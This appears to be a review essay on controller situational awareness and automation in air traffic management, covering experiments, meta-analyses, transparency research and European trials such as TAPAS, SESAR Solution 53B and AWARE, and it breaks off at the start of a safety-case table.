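In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. They varied how much control participants kept, then made the system fail. Participants with low situational awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended on how much control participants had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because participants had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

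Participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the levels of control, so a workload questionnaire alone would not have revealed the problem. The experiment demonstrates the middle of the chain, from awareness to recovery, well, but participants had only one task and no traffic to control.

For controllers, the closest equivalent is a pair of experiments in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005). Experienced controllers used an aid to find conflicts in a simulation of "free flight", in which pilots would share responsibility for decisions about their routes. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict less well than they did without it.

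A single conflict is a narrow basis for a conclusion, although such events matter most. The result does not establish why the controllers did worse. They may have stopped checking, which would be complacency, or they may have looked at the two aircraft without recognising the problem. Using awareness probes and eye tracking together could separate these explanations.

An earlier experiment by the same pair, from 2001, compared active control with passive monitoring. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) reports that controllers in the experiment paid less attention to flights they were not controlling and updated their picture of those flights less often. This is evidence from controllers for the first two steps of the chain.

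*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) later confirmed that controllers' performance drops significantly when automation is imperfect. With reliable automation, they found conflicts better and sooner than by hand. Conflicts the automation missed seemed to do more harm than false alarms, though the difference was marginal, possibly because a false alarm draws attention to two aircraft while a missed conflict gives the controller no cue. Controllers also felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect, so visible errors may help people stay self-reliant.

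Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, concluded that advisories help in both light and heavy traffic as long as their reliability is above a certain threshold. That threshold should depend on how well controllers catch the tool's errors. Suppose controllers working alone miss 2 conflicts in 1,000. With a tool, a conflict goes unnoticed only if the tool and the controller both miss it. If controllers catch half of the conflicts the tool misses, they miss fewer conflicts with the tool than without it as long as the tool misses fewer than 4 in 1,000. If they catch nine in ten, the tool can miss almost 20 in 1,000. This calculation ignores false alarms and late detections, but it shows that a loss of awareness doesn't necessarily make a tool harmful, although the tool has to be more reliable to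 be useful.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Onnasch led a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). It supported a pattern now known as the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that more automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but make performance worse when it fails. They expect this decline to come from a loss of situational awareness.

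Few experiments had reported effect sizes, so the researchers could not average them. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair. For example, three degrees of automation give three pairs. If the more automated condition scored higher in one pair and lower in two, tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. A value of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

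| Result | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after it stopped | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | about 0.11 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The improvement in routine performance is well supported. The other results are less certain, partly because the tests were one-sided, meaning they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.06 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for awareness. The published one-sided p-value for workload is 0.056, but the published test statistic (t = −1.28 with 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four. Awareness fell in five, rose in two and showed no relation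 in four.

The awareness results also combine different measures. Besides probes and questionnaires, the researchers counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of lost awareness. But someone who understands the situation may still follow wrong advice out of complacency. The average of −0.29 therefore mixes lost awareness with complacency.

Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts, and one was Metzger and Parasuraman's study of controllers. That study has a tau of zero on every measure, which is surprising because Metzger and Parasuraman had reported both benefits and a conflict that controllers detected poorly. The meta-analysis's method may have hidden both effects, because it treated every non-significant difference as a tie and merged several outcomes into one ranking. The meta-analysis contains no evidence of the lumberjack effect in professional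 controllers.

The meta-analysis's most practical finding is that the harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In experiments that made this change, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. That average appears to come from only two experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1.00, both by researchers who also wrote the meta-analysis. The finding is plausible, since choosing an action requires more thought than approving one, but the average is much less reliable than it looks.

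If the boundary is real, conflict detectors and solution space diagrams are on the safer side because they leave the choice to the controller. A tool at level 2 of the current Master Plan crosses the boundary when it proposes a single solution. Some of the damage to awareness might then occur before level 3, even though the controller still approves every clearance.

### A dispute over nuclear control rooms

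The sharpest criticism comes from research on professional nuclear power plant operators. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. Their situational awareness *rose* with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

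Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a fair test. The automation helped crews follow a procedure, and it kept working during the "failure", which was a plant valve that did not close. Working automation should help people deal with a broken valve. The researchers measured awareness by asking which plant values were important, which an operator can know from training without knowing the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a sizeable drop in performance. The crews did report feeling further out of the loop with more automation, which fits the lumberjack pattern.

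The nuclear experiment is still relevant to air traffic control, despite the strong objection about the valve. Controllers need to handle a tool that misses a conflict, which the experiment did not imitate. They also need to handle an emergency descent while the tool works normally, which is much closer to the broken valve. More automation could hurt in the first case and help in the second.

Jamieson and Skraaning also argue more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot predict how people will work in a control room from experiments with simple tasks. This is a good reason to distrust exact predictions, but the controller experiments show that at least part of the pattern can occur in a realistic job. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has yet settled how far the effect applies to real workplaces.

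### Can transparency keep people in the loop?

If people lose situational awareness because they can't see what the automation is doing, showing them might solve the problem. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems. They report that transparency has a promising effect on awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it.

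The detailed results are less encouraging for awareness, which only nine experiments measured. Some found an improvement and others found no effect. In one experiment with a helicopter and drones, awareness improved on SAGAT's probes but not on SART's self-ratings. Workload rose in two of the 17 experiments and fell or did not change in the others.

Transparency did better at helping people separate good proposals from bad ones. In experiments on planning missions for unmanned vehicles, participants accepted more correct plans and rejected more faulty ones when they could see more of the system's reasoning. This is evidence against the fear that reasons only make bad advice more persuasive. But an out-of-the-loop controller has to notice problems the system has not flagged, which is harder than checking a plan it has proposed.

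Other summaries are more cautious. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that transparency helps people use automation more accurately, but that letting them choose how much information they see adds no benefit over a fixed setting. The "Why?" button that several controllers have asked for may therefore not improve their decisions.

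#### What nuclear operators missed

Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) are especially useful because the participants were licensed nuclear operators. As van de Merwe and colleagues report, the first two experiments made the automatic control of individual components more visible. The operators found the task less complex and performed better, responding faster to disturbances. Their self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, when spoken messages told them what had failed and why. Workload and the response to problems also improved in that experiment.

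The third experiment had a different result. An automated agent started up the whole plant, and extra displays listed what it was doing and had done. With these displays, operators' awareness and workload did not change, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. A likely explanation is that the displays drew attention away from the plant and toward the agent. An air traffic display that describes the tool's reasoning in detail could have the same effect, whereas marking the two aircraft involved would at least keep the controller looking at the traffic.

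#### Results from ships and aircraft

Research on ships supports transparency more strongly. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. According to van de Merwe's doctoral dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload. The task resembles conflict resolution, though ships move far more slowly than aircraft and a navigator looks after only one vessel.

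A recent American experiment probed awareness directly while the automation took over and returned work. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 Army aviators on a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks, such as keeping a target centred and answering radio calls. The software estimated workload and either suggested automating a task (a voluntary handoff) or did so without asking (a forced one). A transparent display showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for a handoff, while an opaque one left them out. The simulation froze at intervals for SAGAT questions, scored from 0 to 1. These are the average results:

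| Display and handoff | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | NASA-TLX workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 61.1 |
| Opaque, voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 61.8 |
| Transparent, forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 62.2 |
| Transparent, voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 59.9 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that opaque displays reduced workload and improved comprehension and projection, and they recommend these displays as the default. Their averages support only the conclusion about comprehension. Projection scores were more than twice as high with transparent displays, and workload ratings hardly differed.

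The workload claim comes from a combined index, in which multitasking and system monitoring scores differed most. The researchers reversed these scores so that higher numbers meant more workload. Before the reversal, aviators did better on both with the transparent displays, scoring 0.80 against 0.63 for multitasking efficiency and 67.5 against 65.2 for monitoring. The recommendation therefore seems to contradict much of the data behind it.

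Even the better-supported results need careful interpretation. One comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated, and one projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. Neither has much to do with anticipating an aircraft's path. The automation was designed to make mistakes, but the trust measures cover ratings, reliance and where aviators looked, and don't establish whether the aviators caught those mistakes.

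#### The missing evidence from controllers

None of this evidence comes from licensed controllers. In 12 of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review, the participants were not experts in the task. The four with experts involved nuclear operators, airline pilots and, in two cases, car drivers. In one experiment, non-professionals played the role of an air traffic controller and had to accept or reject advisories.

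The European trials with controllers do not fill this gap. ARTIMATION relied on self-ratings of awareness, and MUFASA and MAHALO included no deliberately faulty advice. The TAPAS project came closer to the necessary test by running its tool with malfunctions. A full test would give controllers more and less transparent versions of the same tool, have it miss a conflict without warning, and use probes to measure what they knew just before the miss.

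### Handing over whole flights

Some researchers would rather change how people and automation divide the work than explain the automation better. De Rooij and colleagues, who include a specialist from the Maastricht control centre, propose assigning each flight to either the automation or the controller. The automation would fully handle some "basic" flights, which need little thought or monitoring, keeping them separated and clearing them to their exit points. The controller would direct the other flights manually, stay responsible for all flights, and be able to take any flight back from the automation.

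The alternative is to divide the work by task, for example by letting the tool find conflicts and the controller solve them. Mercer, Homola and colleagues studied such divisions at NASA, with one controller in a single sector and varying traffic. De Rooij and colleagues cite a study from this line of research in which controllers who no longer searched for conflicts had lower awareness and used less efficient solutions. Searching for conflicts apparently gives controllers knowledge they need to solve those conflicts.

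When the automation takes over whole flights, the controller still finds, solves and monitors conflicts among the remaining flights. But there can also be mixed conflicts, between a flight managed by the controller and one managed by the automation. If the automation takes six of twelve flights, 36 of the 66 possible pairs are mixed. Most pairs will never come close to each other, but the controller still has to consider the delegated flights when choosing a turn or a level.

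De Rooij and colleagues describe three ways to handle a mixed conflict. The controller could solve it or delegate the second flight as well, the automation could propose a solution, or the automation could steer its own flight around the controller's. The third option would take the least effort from the controller, but it would sometimes cause an unnecessarily long detour because only one aircraft may move.

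The concept has had one small test, an earlier simulation in which six controllers could delegate flights to the system and take them back. The controllers accepted the arrangement but chose which flights to delegate in ways the researchers had not expected. They also seemed to pay less attention to the delegated flights, as if they had dropped them from their mental picture. If so, delegation confines the out-of-the-loop problem to part of the traffic rather than removing it, and the problem shows up when a delegated flight conflicts with one the controller still handles.

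Designers face a trade-off in choosing which flights to delegate to the system. Controllers can safely forget flights that never come near others, but they already spend little effort on them. De Rooij and colleagues note that a 1990s proposal to set such flights apart brought little relief for this reason. Delegating flights that need more work would save more effort, but these flights are also the most likely to become involved in a mixed conflict.

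A simple warning might help. At Maastricht, the planner can already add a potential conflict to a list on the executive controller's screen, and the automation could do the same for mixed conflicts. De Rooij and colleagues think that briefly highlighting a change to a delegated flight may be enough in most situations. They based their account of how controllers would work on previous research and on watching two controllers for two hours each. They planned to check it with a larger experiment in which delegated flights would suddenly appear on the screen, to simulate a controller having completely forgotten them.

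### Giving work back to the controller

Adaptive automation changes how much work the system does during a shift, for example when the controller's workload becomes too high or too low. In theory, it takes on work when controllers are busy and returns it before they lose track of the traffic. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that it generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggests that it also helps people recognise and recover from failures.

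Timing could be a problem in air traffic control, because a system that takes over ten flights when the controller is overloaded and returns them five minutes later gives back traffic the controller has not been following. The Army experiment suggests that it also matters who makes the switch. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones. Part of this difference may simply reflect that people who turn on the automation themselves remember which task they automated. Perception, another part of awareness, was somewhat lower with voluntary handoffs, at 0.56 against 0.64. An overloaded controller may also be too busy to decide what to hand over.

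Manual practice addresses skill loss more directly. Controllers could handle some traffic without the tool each week, or practise in a simulator. Simulator sessions would keep their skills fresh but cannot replace active work during the shift, because they don't make controllers aware of the live traffic. De Rooij and colleagues expect controllers who keep steering part of the traffic to maintain both their skills and their awareness of traffic, but their trial with six controllers did not test skills over time.

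Training could also let controllers experience the tool's failures before they rely on it. Earlier research had found that this changes how people use automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included such training. Their participants met the first failure unprepared, so the drop in performance may be larger than for people who had practised. A simulator course could easily include faulty advisories. To find out whether the benefit lasts, researchers would have to wait several months and then let the tool fail again without warning.

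## What have simulations at automation levels 2 and 3 found?

In the TAPAS project, Spanish controllers supervised a tool that found conflicts, chose solutions and carried them out. Whenever it malfunctioned, they noticed and took over. The trial was too short and too loosely measured to establish much about safety. The controllers disagreed about whether such a tool was acceptable, although they found levels 1 and 2 workable. Larger European validations have found lower workload, but the tools they tested leave every action to the controller. A 2026 study of an assistant that can act by itself includes interviews but no measurements of workload or awareness.

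### A traffic plan for the whole day

TAPAS ran from 2020 to 2022 and used the 2020 definitions of the automation levels. Its first exercise covered flow management. Staff from ENAIRE, which provides air traffic services in Spain, spent one day learning the tools and two days using them at all three levels. They planned traffic for the Madrid control centre on some of the busiest days of 2019, which the developers had kept out of the data for training and testing the AI. Valle and colleagues observed the participants, gave them questionnaires on workload, situational awareness and automation, and debriefed them.

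At level 1, the flow managers chose their own remedies and calculated ground delays by hand. At level 2, the AI proposed a solution and the flow manager decided whether to implement it. At level 3, the AI implemented the solution while the flow manager monitored.

Level 1 was supposed to represent current practice, but it left out CASA, the algorithm that already allocates ground delays, so it involved more work than a flow manager normally does. Any relief participants felt at levels 2 and 3 may have come partly from getting back help they normally have.

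At level 2, flow managers also could not accept only part of the AI's plan. They normally deal with one overloaded sector at a time, but the plan covered all of them together. For example, if a plan delayed 60 flights to relieve four sectors, and the flow manager objected to the delays for one sector, they would have to either approve delays that seemed wrong or give up the help for the other three. This makes human approval a weak safeguard against mistakes in part of a plan.

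The participants did not object to planning for all sectors at once, as long as the rules were fair and did not favour one airline or country. They wanted to see the effects by sector instead of by flight, with totals such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They considered the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access. They had no use during operations for a step-by-step record of how the algorithm reached its solution, but thought it could help in training and certification.

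They agreed that level 3 was feasible without many explanations, provided the tool proved effective in continued use. They still wanted totals describing what a plan would do, which a flow manager can compare with the next day's results. The decision-tree explanations instead described why the AI had delayed a particular flight.

### Two Madrid sectors and no planner

The conflict exercise took place several months later and also lasted three days. Controllers worked two en-route sectors above flight level 345, Domingo upper and Toledo upper, one at a time. The simulation used traffic from three days in June and July 2019 and ran on SACTA, the platform Spanish controllers use operationally. Another person played the pilots, and the executive controller worked without a planner.

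At levels 1 and 2, the tool showed predicted conflicts and possible clearances, and the controller initiated every action. At level 3, the tool implemented its own clearances. The AI was trained on a year of traffic in the Barcelona centre's sectors, so the Madrid trial also gave some idea of how it worked in airspace it had not been trained on. In a presentation of the project, the SESAR Joint Undertaking names transfer to new settings as one of the main challenges for AI in air traffic management, because a system trained on one dataset may not be valid in another context. The controllers asked for solutions that respected each aircraft's maximum altitude and other basic rules, which suggests that some proposals did not.

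At first the tool ran on a second screen. The project team later moved it onto the radar screen, and the controllers found this very useful because they no longer had to look away from the traffic. They learned to use it quickly, but a separate drawing of the conflict told them nothing that the radar had not already shown. Most of them needed only five items:

- the callsigns of the aircraft in conflict
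- the time left
- the separation at the closest point of approach
- the best solution
- when or where the aircraft should return to its flight plan

Participants wanted to see one solution by default, with the option to look for others. They also wanted stronger colours to draw attention to urgent conflicts.

Controllers tended to accept a clearance they disagreed with if it solved the conflict. They seem to have accepted advice more readily than controllers in MUFASA accepted colleagues' solutions, but Valle and colleagues do not report how often the Madrid controllers accepted advice. At level 3, accepting a clearance required no action because the tool had already implemented it. The controllers often had very little time between the detection of a conflict and its solution, so some may have accepted a clearance because it was too late to arrange a better one.

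Most controllers thought that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding. Valle and colleagues conclude that users need trust in the system more than explanations, especially for conflict resolution. The conflict exercise is weak support for this because the tool did not explain its choices, so controllers could say they did not miss explanations but could not compare working with and without them. Their answers may also reflect how easy the conflicts were to understand, since an experienced controller can often see from the radar why a turn works.

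The results do support showing the expected effect of a solution before the controller decides, which the participants found more valuable than explanations.

Valle and colleagues also warn that one bad failure can quickly destroy trust that took a long time to build. They list smaller causes of distrust too, such as solutions that create a harder problem later or turn an aircraft without specifying when it should resume its route.

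Opinions on level 3 were mixed. The controllers feared losing their skills and wanted the system to alert them to its malfunctions. In CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, project coordinator José Manuel Cordero describes "impressive user acceptance". That description fits the flow exercise and the lower levels of conflict resolution better than level 3. According to the same article, trainers and industry representatives also took part in the tests, so some of the acceptance may have come from people who would not use the tool at work.

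### Why catching every malfunction is weak evidence

The conflict tool malfunctioned in some of the level 3 runs. The controller noticed every time, took over and solved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues had expected this because the participants were well trained.

The result is still useful because the controllers had no planner to notice what they missed, and they were supervising a tool that had been doing part of their job. If people could not take over from level 3 automation at all, the problem should have appeared here.

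The difficulty of the test depends on what went wrong, which Valle and colleagues do not describe. It is fairly easy to notice that a tool has stopped producing solutions, but much harder to notice that it has missed one conflict while solving all the others. The phrase "remaining conflicts" may mean that the tool stopped partway through a run.

Noticing a malfunction is also only the first step in recovering from it. Early and late discoveries both count as detection, although a late one leaves time only for a sharper turn, as with aircraft A and B. Researchers would need the time each controller took and the smallest distance between the aircraft to distinguish the two, and Valle and colleagues publish neither.

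They also do not report how many malfunction runs there were. Even ten independent runs without a miss would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent, and repeated runs by the same few controllers would be weaker evidence.

The participants were also unusually well prepared. They had controlled traffic by hand throughout their careers and had used the tool for days at most. They knew they were testing a prototype, so they had good reason to watch it closely. A controller who has supervised a reliable tool for five years may check it less often and have less practice at taking over.

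The published results consist of opinions and observations. Valle and colleagues do not report the number of participants or any scores for workload, situational awareness or safety. They recommend that further research use more extensive measures of human performance. CORDIS's *Towards an Automated and exPlainable ATM System* lists a separate validation report, meant to combine the data and feedback from both exercises.

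TAPAS was at an early stage, which helps explain these gaps. Technology readiness levels run from 1, where the basic principles are established, to 9, where a system works in operation. According to CORDIS, TAPAS fully reached level 1 and partly reached level 2, with prototypes built for testing. Its results could therefore help researchers decide what to investigate next, but could not show that a finished product was safe.

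### Larger validations of less automated tools

The SESAR programme has tested more mature conflict tools in larger exercises, but these tools automate less. It calls each package of tools and procedures a "solution". The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 10.02a SPR/INTEROP-OSED for V3* (2019) covers seven exercises by air traffic service providers and manufacturers across Europe. Five were in en-route airspace, and two included the busy airspace around airports. The tools predicted conflicts, offered what-if probes, showed which other clearances would be free of conflict ("what-else"), and warned when an aircraft deviated from its expected path. The controller still had to decide how to resolve a conflict and give the clearance, so the automation corresponds roughly to level 1 in the current Master Plan.

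Human-factors specialists assessed ten of the twelve main claims in SESAR's process, using real-time simulations, interviews and workshops. They judged the tools in five exercises mature enough to begin full validation, phase V3. The other two exercises used flight paths transmitted by the aircraft's own computers, and the specialists judged that concept ready for V3 too. Neither judgment means the tools were ready for use. The specialists also recorded 22 pages of recommendations, which in SESAR's process are proposals that still need analysis.

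Solution 53B, which predicted conflicts more accurately, continued part of this work in 2022. The Bulgarian simulation compared current working methods with TESLA, a tool that also recommended and ranked solutions. Nine licensed controllers used it in the en-route and airport-area sectors around Sofia, where 0, 30 or 50 per cent of aircraft transmitted their planned paths. Every scenario included emergencies or other abnormal situations.

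The SESAR Joint Undertaking reported lower workload with the new tools in the Bulgarian and Swiss simulations. Swiss controllers lost less time on false conflicts and did less mental calculation because they could see each aircraft's planned movements. Bulgarian controllers also reported better situational awareness. These findings are consistent, since a display that removes false alarms can both save work and make traffic easier to follow. But the human performance report gives no workload scores, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

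The specialists considered the Bulgarian feedback "a solid base for statistical significance" but reported no significance tests. The percentages for job satisfaction and shift organisation fit 12 replies for each type of airspace, so some of the nine controllers must have answered more than once.

In Sofia, the controllers handling traffic near the airport found TESLA's solutions less useful than the en-route controllers did. They considered the solutions correct, but the solutions did not always fit their planned landing order. However, 83 per cent of the replies for the airport sectors predicted a "positive" effect on job satisfaction, while 83 per cent of those for the en-route sector predicted only a "slightly positive" one. Controllers may have liked other parts of the tool, such as its better predictions, so a favourable opinion of a whole system is poor evidence that its advice is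 good.

Controllers in Poland found the extra information a burden. Although the traffic samples came from periods of medium traffic, the controllers thought there was too much traffic to work efficiently and study the aircraft data at the same time. They also considered their training insufficient. This and the unstable simulator may explain much of the difficulty, but the result fits the complaint in Sofia that the display was occasionally overwhelming when several aircraft were in conflict.

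#### When a correct prediction was not reassuring

The Swiss simulation included a function called "descend when ready". The tool checked the descent path planned by the aircraft's computer for conflicts, so that the controller could clear the flight to descend at the best moment for saving fuel. Controllers felt uncomfortable giving this clearance when another aircraft was below, even though they knew the planned path would keep the two apart.

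The controllers had a sound reason, since the prediction was useful only if the aircraft followed the planned path, and pilots might take "when ready" as permission to descend whenever they liked. The controllers wanted a monitor that would keep checking the descent against the prediction and warn them if the two no longer matched. They also suggested a clearer phrase for telling pilots to follow the computer's plan. Explaining why the original prediction was safe would not have solved either problem.

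The specialists also recommended that the display show the quality of each conflict prediction. Some aircraft transmit more detailed data than others, so the tool can predict their paths better. Controllers said they could leave larger margins where the prediction was poor. Knowing how far to rely on a warning may be more useful to a controller in busy traffic than an explanation of the algorithm behind it.

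#### Failures the simulations left out

In some runs of Solution 53B, the tool lost the data from the aircraft. The controllers continued without difficulty because the tool warned them and returned to its older, familiar method of prediction. The specialists acknowledge that the runs did not fully cover degraded operation, for example with corrupted data, which could produce a confident but wrong prediction without any warning.

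They nevertheless answered "yes" when asked whether they had tested the solution in sufficiently realistic conditions, including abnormal and degraded ones. The comments beside that answer mention the limited number of Polish runs, the technical problems and the partial testing of failures, so the overall verdict is more favourable than the evidence on this point. Questions about trust in the automation and the return to manual work also remained open.

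### An assistant that gives the controller 30 seconds

A more recent European project, AWARE, is developing an AI assistant that can advise en-route controllers or act itself. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant's conflict tool, which follows fixed rules, although the assistant also contains AI modules. The tool looks 15 minutes ahead and monitors pairs of aircraft that will pass within 10 nautical miles of each other and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically, even if they will not lose separation.

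In advisory mode, the assistant proposes a solution and the controller remains in charge of every task. In execution mode, it announces a solution, gives the controller 30 seconds and then carries it out. Pérez-Castán and colleagues match these modes to EASA levels 2A and 2B, but they describe execution mode both as the assistant acting by itself after informing the controller and as it acting only if the controller accepts. The difference matters most when a busy controller does not answer. If the assistant can then proceed, the mode resembles Master Plan level 3, but if it needs approval, the mode is closer to level 2.

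For each possible manoeuvre, the tool records whether it would be free of conflict and, if not, which other aircraft would be in the way. It also records how long the solution remains valid, whether another sector has to agree and whether the controller will need to give a second clearance later. These records from the search are enough to answer many "why not?" questions without a separate model to imitate the algorithm.

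#### A worked conflict

Pérez-Castán and colleagues give an example based on Swiss traffic from 4 July 2025, with entry times changed to create conflicts. One aircraft, EWG, is cruising at flight level 370, and another, EZS, is descending towards the same level. They will pass 1.5 nautical miles apart in two minutes.

The tool tested nine manoeuvres and rejected seven. Six of these would have caused a conflict with a third aircraft, AFR, which was cruising at level 380. The two that worked would each send EWG directly to a later waypoint. The tool ranked the nearer waypoint higher because it changed the route less. If a controller asked why EWG could not climb 1,000 feet, a short and useful explanation would be that AFR is there.

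The proposed solution was less practical than it looked. Both usable waypoints lay in the next sector, so the controller would have had to coordinate with colleagues there, and only two minutes remained. The tool's options did not include turns by a given number of degrees or changes of speed, so it could not have proposed the 10° right turn that separates aircraft A and B in the earlier example.

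The tool checks whether each solution still works if the manoeuvre starts immediately, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds. In execution mode, if the assistant waits the full 30 seconds before sending the clearance, the pilot's response time will delay the manoeuvre beyond the latest start that the tool has checked. Designers could have the tool check a later start or shorten the wait, since both values are adjustable, but a shorter wait would give the controller less time to find a reason to object.

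#### What controllers said in Malmö

In November 2025, controllers from service providers in several countries examined the tool at the Malmö control centre in Sweden. A small window beside the aircraft labels showed the selected solution, which they could accept or cancel with a mouse click. The researchers then interviewed nine controllers, individually and in groups, to find faults and gather opinions. The researchers report no scores for workload, situational awareness or safety.

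The controllers overwhelmingly preferred getting advice over full automation, mainly because they would remain legally responsible for the result. They wanted explanations early, while there was still time to judge whether a solution would work. They thought the assistant should carry out solutions on its own only as a last resort before the short-term conflict alert, when a controller had too little time or awareness to act.

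Using execution mode in this way would leave routine decisions to the controller, who would still find and solve most conflicts by hand. But the assistant would act in the most urgent situations, when the controller has the least chance to check it. Its solutions would need to be very reliable, and it could not depend on a 30-second consultation with a controller who might already have lost track of the traffic.

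Many of the Malmö controllers preferred several alternatives when they had time, and some would accept a single solution under high workload if they trusted the tool. The Madrid controllers wanted one solution with the option to search for more. A display that shows one solution first and the others on request could suit both groups, although the Malmö controllers also asked for a what-if probe to test their own ideas.

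They gave an example of how correct advice could increase workload. A tool might propose that two aircraft cross 7 nautical miles apart, above the 5-mile minimum, but a controller whose colleagues normally leave more space would feel compelled to watch the aircraft until they had passed. The controllers usually added a buffer of 2 to 5 nautical miles to the minimum in en-route airspace, so the 6.9 miles between aircraft A and B after a 10° turn would be slightly too little for them, even though it meets the minimum.

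Local rules caused further problems. Neighbouring sectors can require different separation, from 3 to 20 nautical miles, and controllers often follow unwritten agreements about handing over traffic. The tool appeared to account only for the formal separation rules. It also relied on direct routes in airspace where controllers often prefer to assign a heading, because a direct route may take the flight into a different control centre from the one in its flight plan.

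Pérez-Castán and colleagues conclude that the feedback supports their design and that the design meets important needs such as transparency and respect for local methods. Their comparison with controllers' practice is less favourable, because some controllers felt that the tool leaned towards automation and presented "the" solution instead of supporting their decision. Recording the reasons for a solution can make it easy to understand, but does not make it suitable if the algorithm lacks the local rules that controllers use.

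#### Other recent trials

ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes a March 2025 experiment that used simulated remote towers to study how controllers interact with explainable AI and how much they trust it. Tower controllers' reactions may not carry over to en-route sectors. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a regulated assessment framework to AI agents. Assessing an agent's skill can complement a workload trial, but an agent that controls traffic well by itself may still be hard to supervise.

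### The trials compared

The evidence is least developed for the tools with the most automation. In the table, "decision support" means the controller chooses and initiates every action.

| Trial | Automation | Participants | Measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS, flow management | Levels 1–3, 2020 definitions | Spanish operational staff, number not published | Questionnaires, observation, debriefing | Participants considered level 3 feasible and wanted to see a plan's effects |
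| TAPAS, conflict resolution | Levels 1–3, 2020 definitions | Spanish controllers, number not published | Questionnaires, observation, debriefing | Levels 1 and 2 workable, opinions on level 3 mixed, every malfunction noticed |
| Solution 10.02a, 2019 | Decision support | Controllers in seven exercises | Simulations with observation, interviews, workshops | Mature enough for further validation |
| Solution 53B, Bulgaria, 2022 | Decision support with ranked solutions | 9 controllers | Workload and awareness questionnaires, recorded data, observation | Lower workload and better reported awareness |
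| Solution 53B, Switzerland, 2022 | Decision support | Controllers, number not given | Workload and awareness questionnaires, time on tasks, observation | Lower workload and acceptable awareness, but discomfort with one descent function |
| Solution 53B, Poland, 2022 | Decision support | Controllers, number not given | Workload and awareness questionnaires, recorded data, observation | Lower reported awareness, with an unfamiliar system and an unstable simulator |
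| Solution 53B, Germany, 2022 | Decision support | Controllers, number not given | Questionnaires, interviews, observation, recorded data | Controllers expected more accurate conflict detection to help them |
| AWARE, Malmö, 2025 | Advisory and execution modes | 9 controllers interviewed | Individual and group interviews | Controllers preferred advice and found mismatches with local practice |

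## What would show that safety is unchanged, and what do regulators and live use add?

A change to air traffic control is safety neutral if it leaves the risk of accidents and serious incidents no higher than before. A tool with known faults can meet this standard, since controllers working without it also miss conflicts. Even a nearly faultless tool may increase risk if the people who rely on it cope badly when it occasionally fails. None of the trials at levels 2 and 3 ran long enough to count accidents, and no affordable trial could. Service providers therefore have to use indirect evidence to argue that safety is unchanged.

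### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a change will be acceptably safe. The people preparing it describe the change, list the hazards it creates or alters, and set criteria for what counts as safe enough. They then estimate the risks, add mitigations where a risk is too high, and gather evidence that the changed system will meet the criteria.

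For a level 3 tool that chooses and sends clearances, part of the argument might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible mitigation | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
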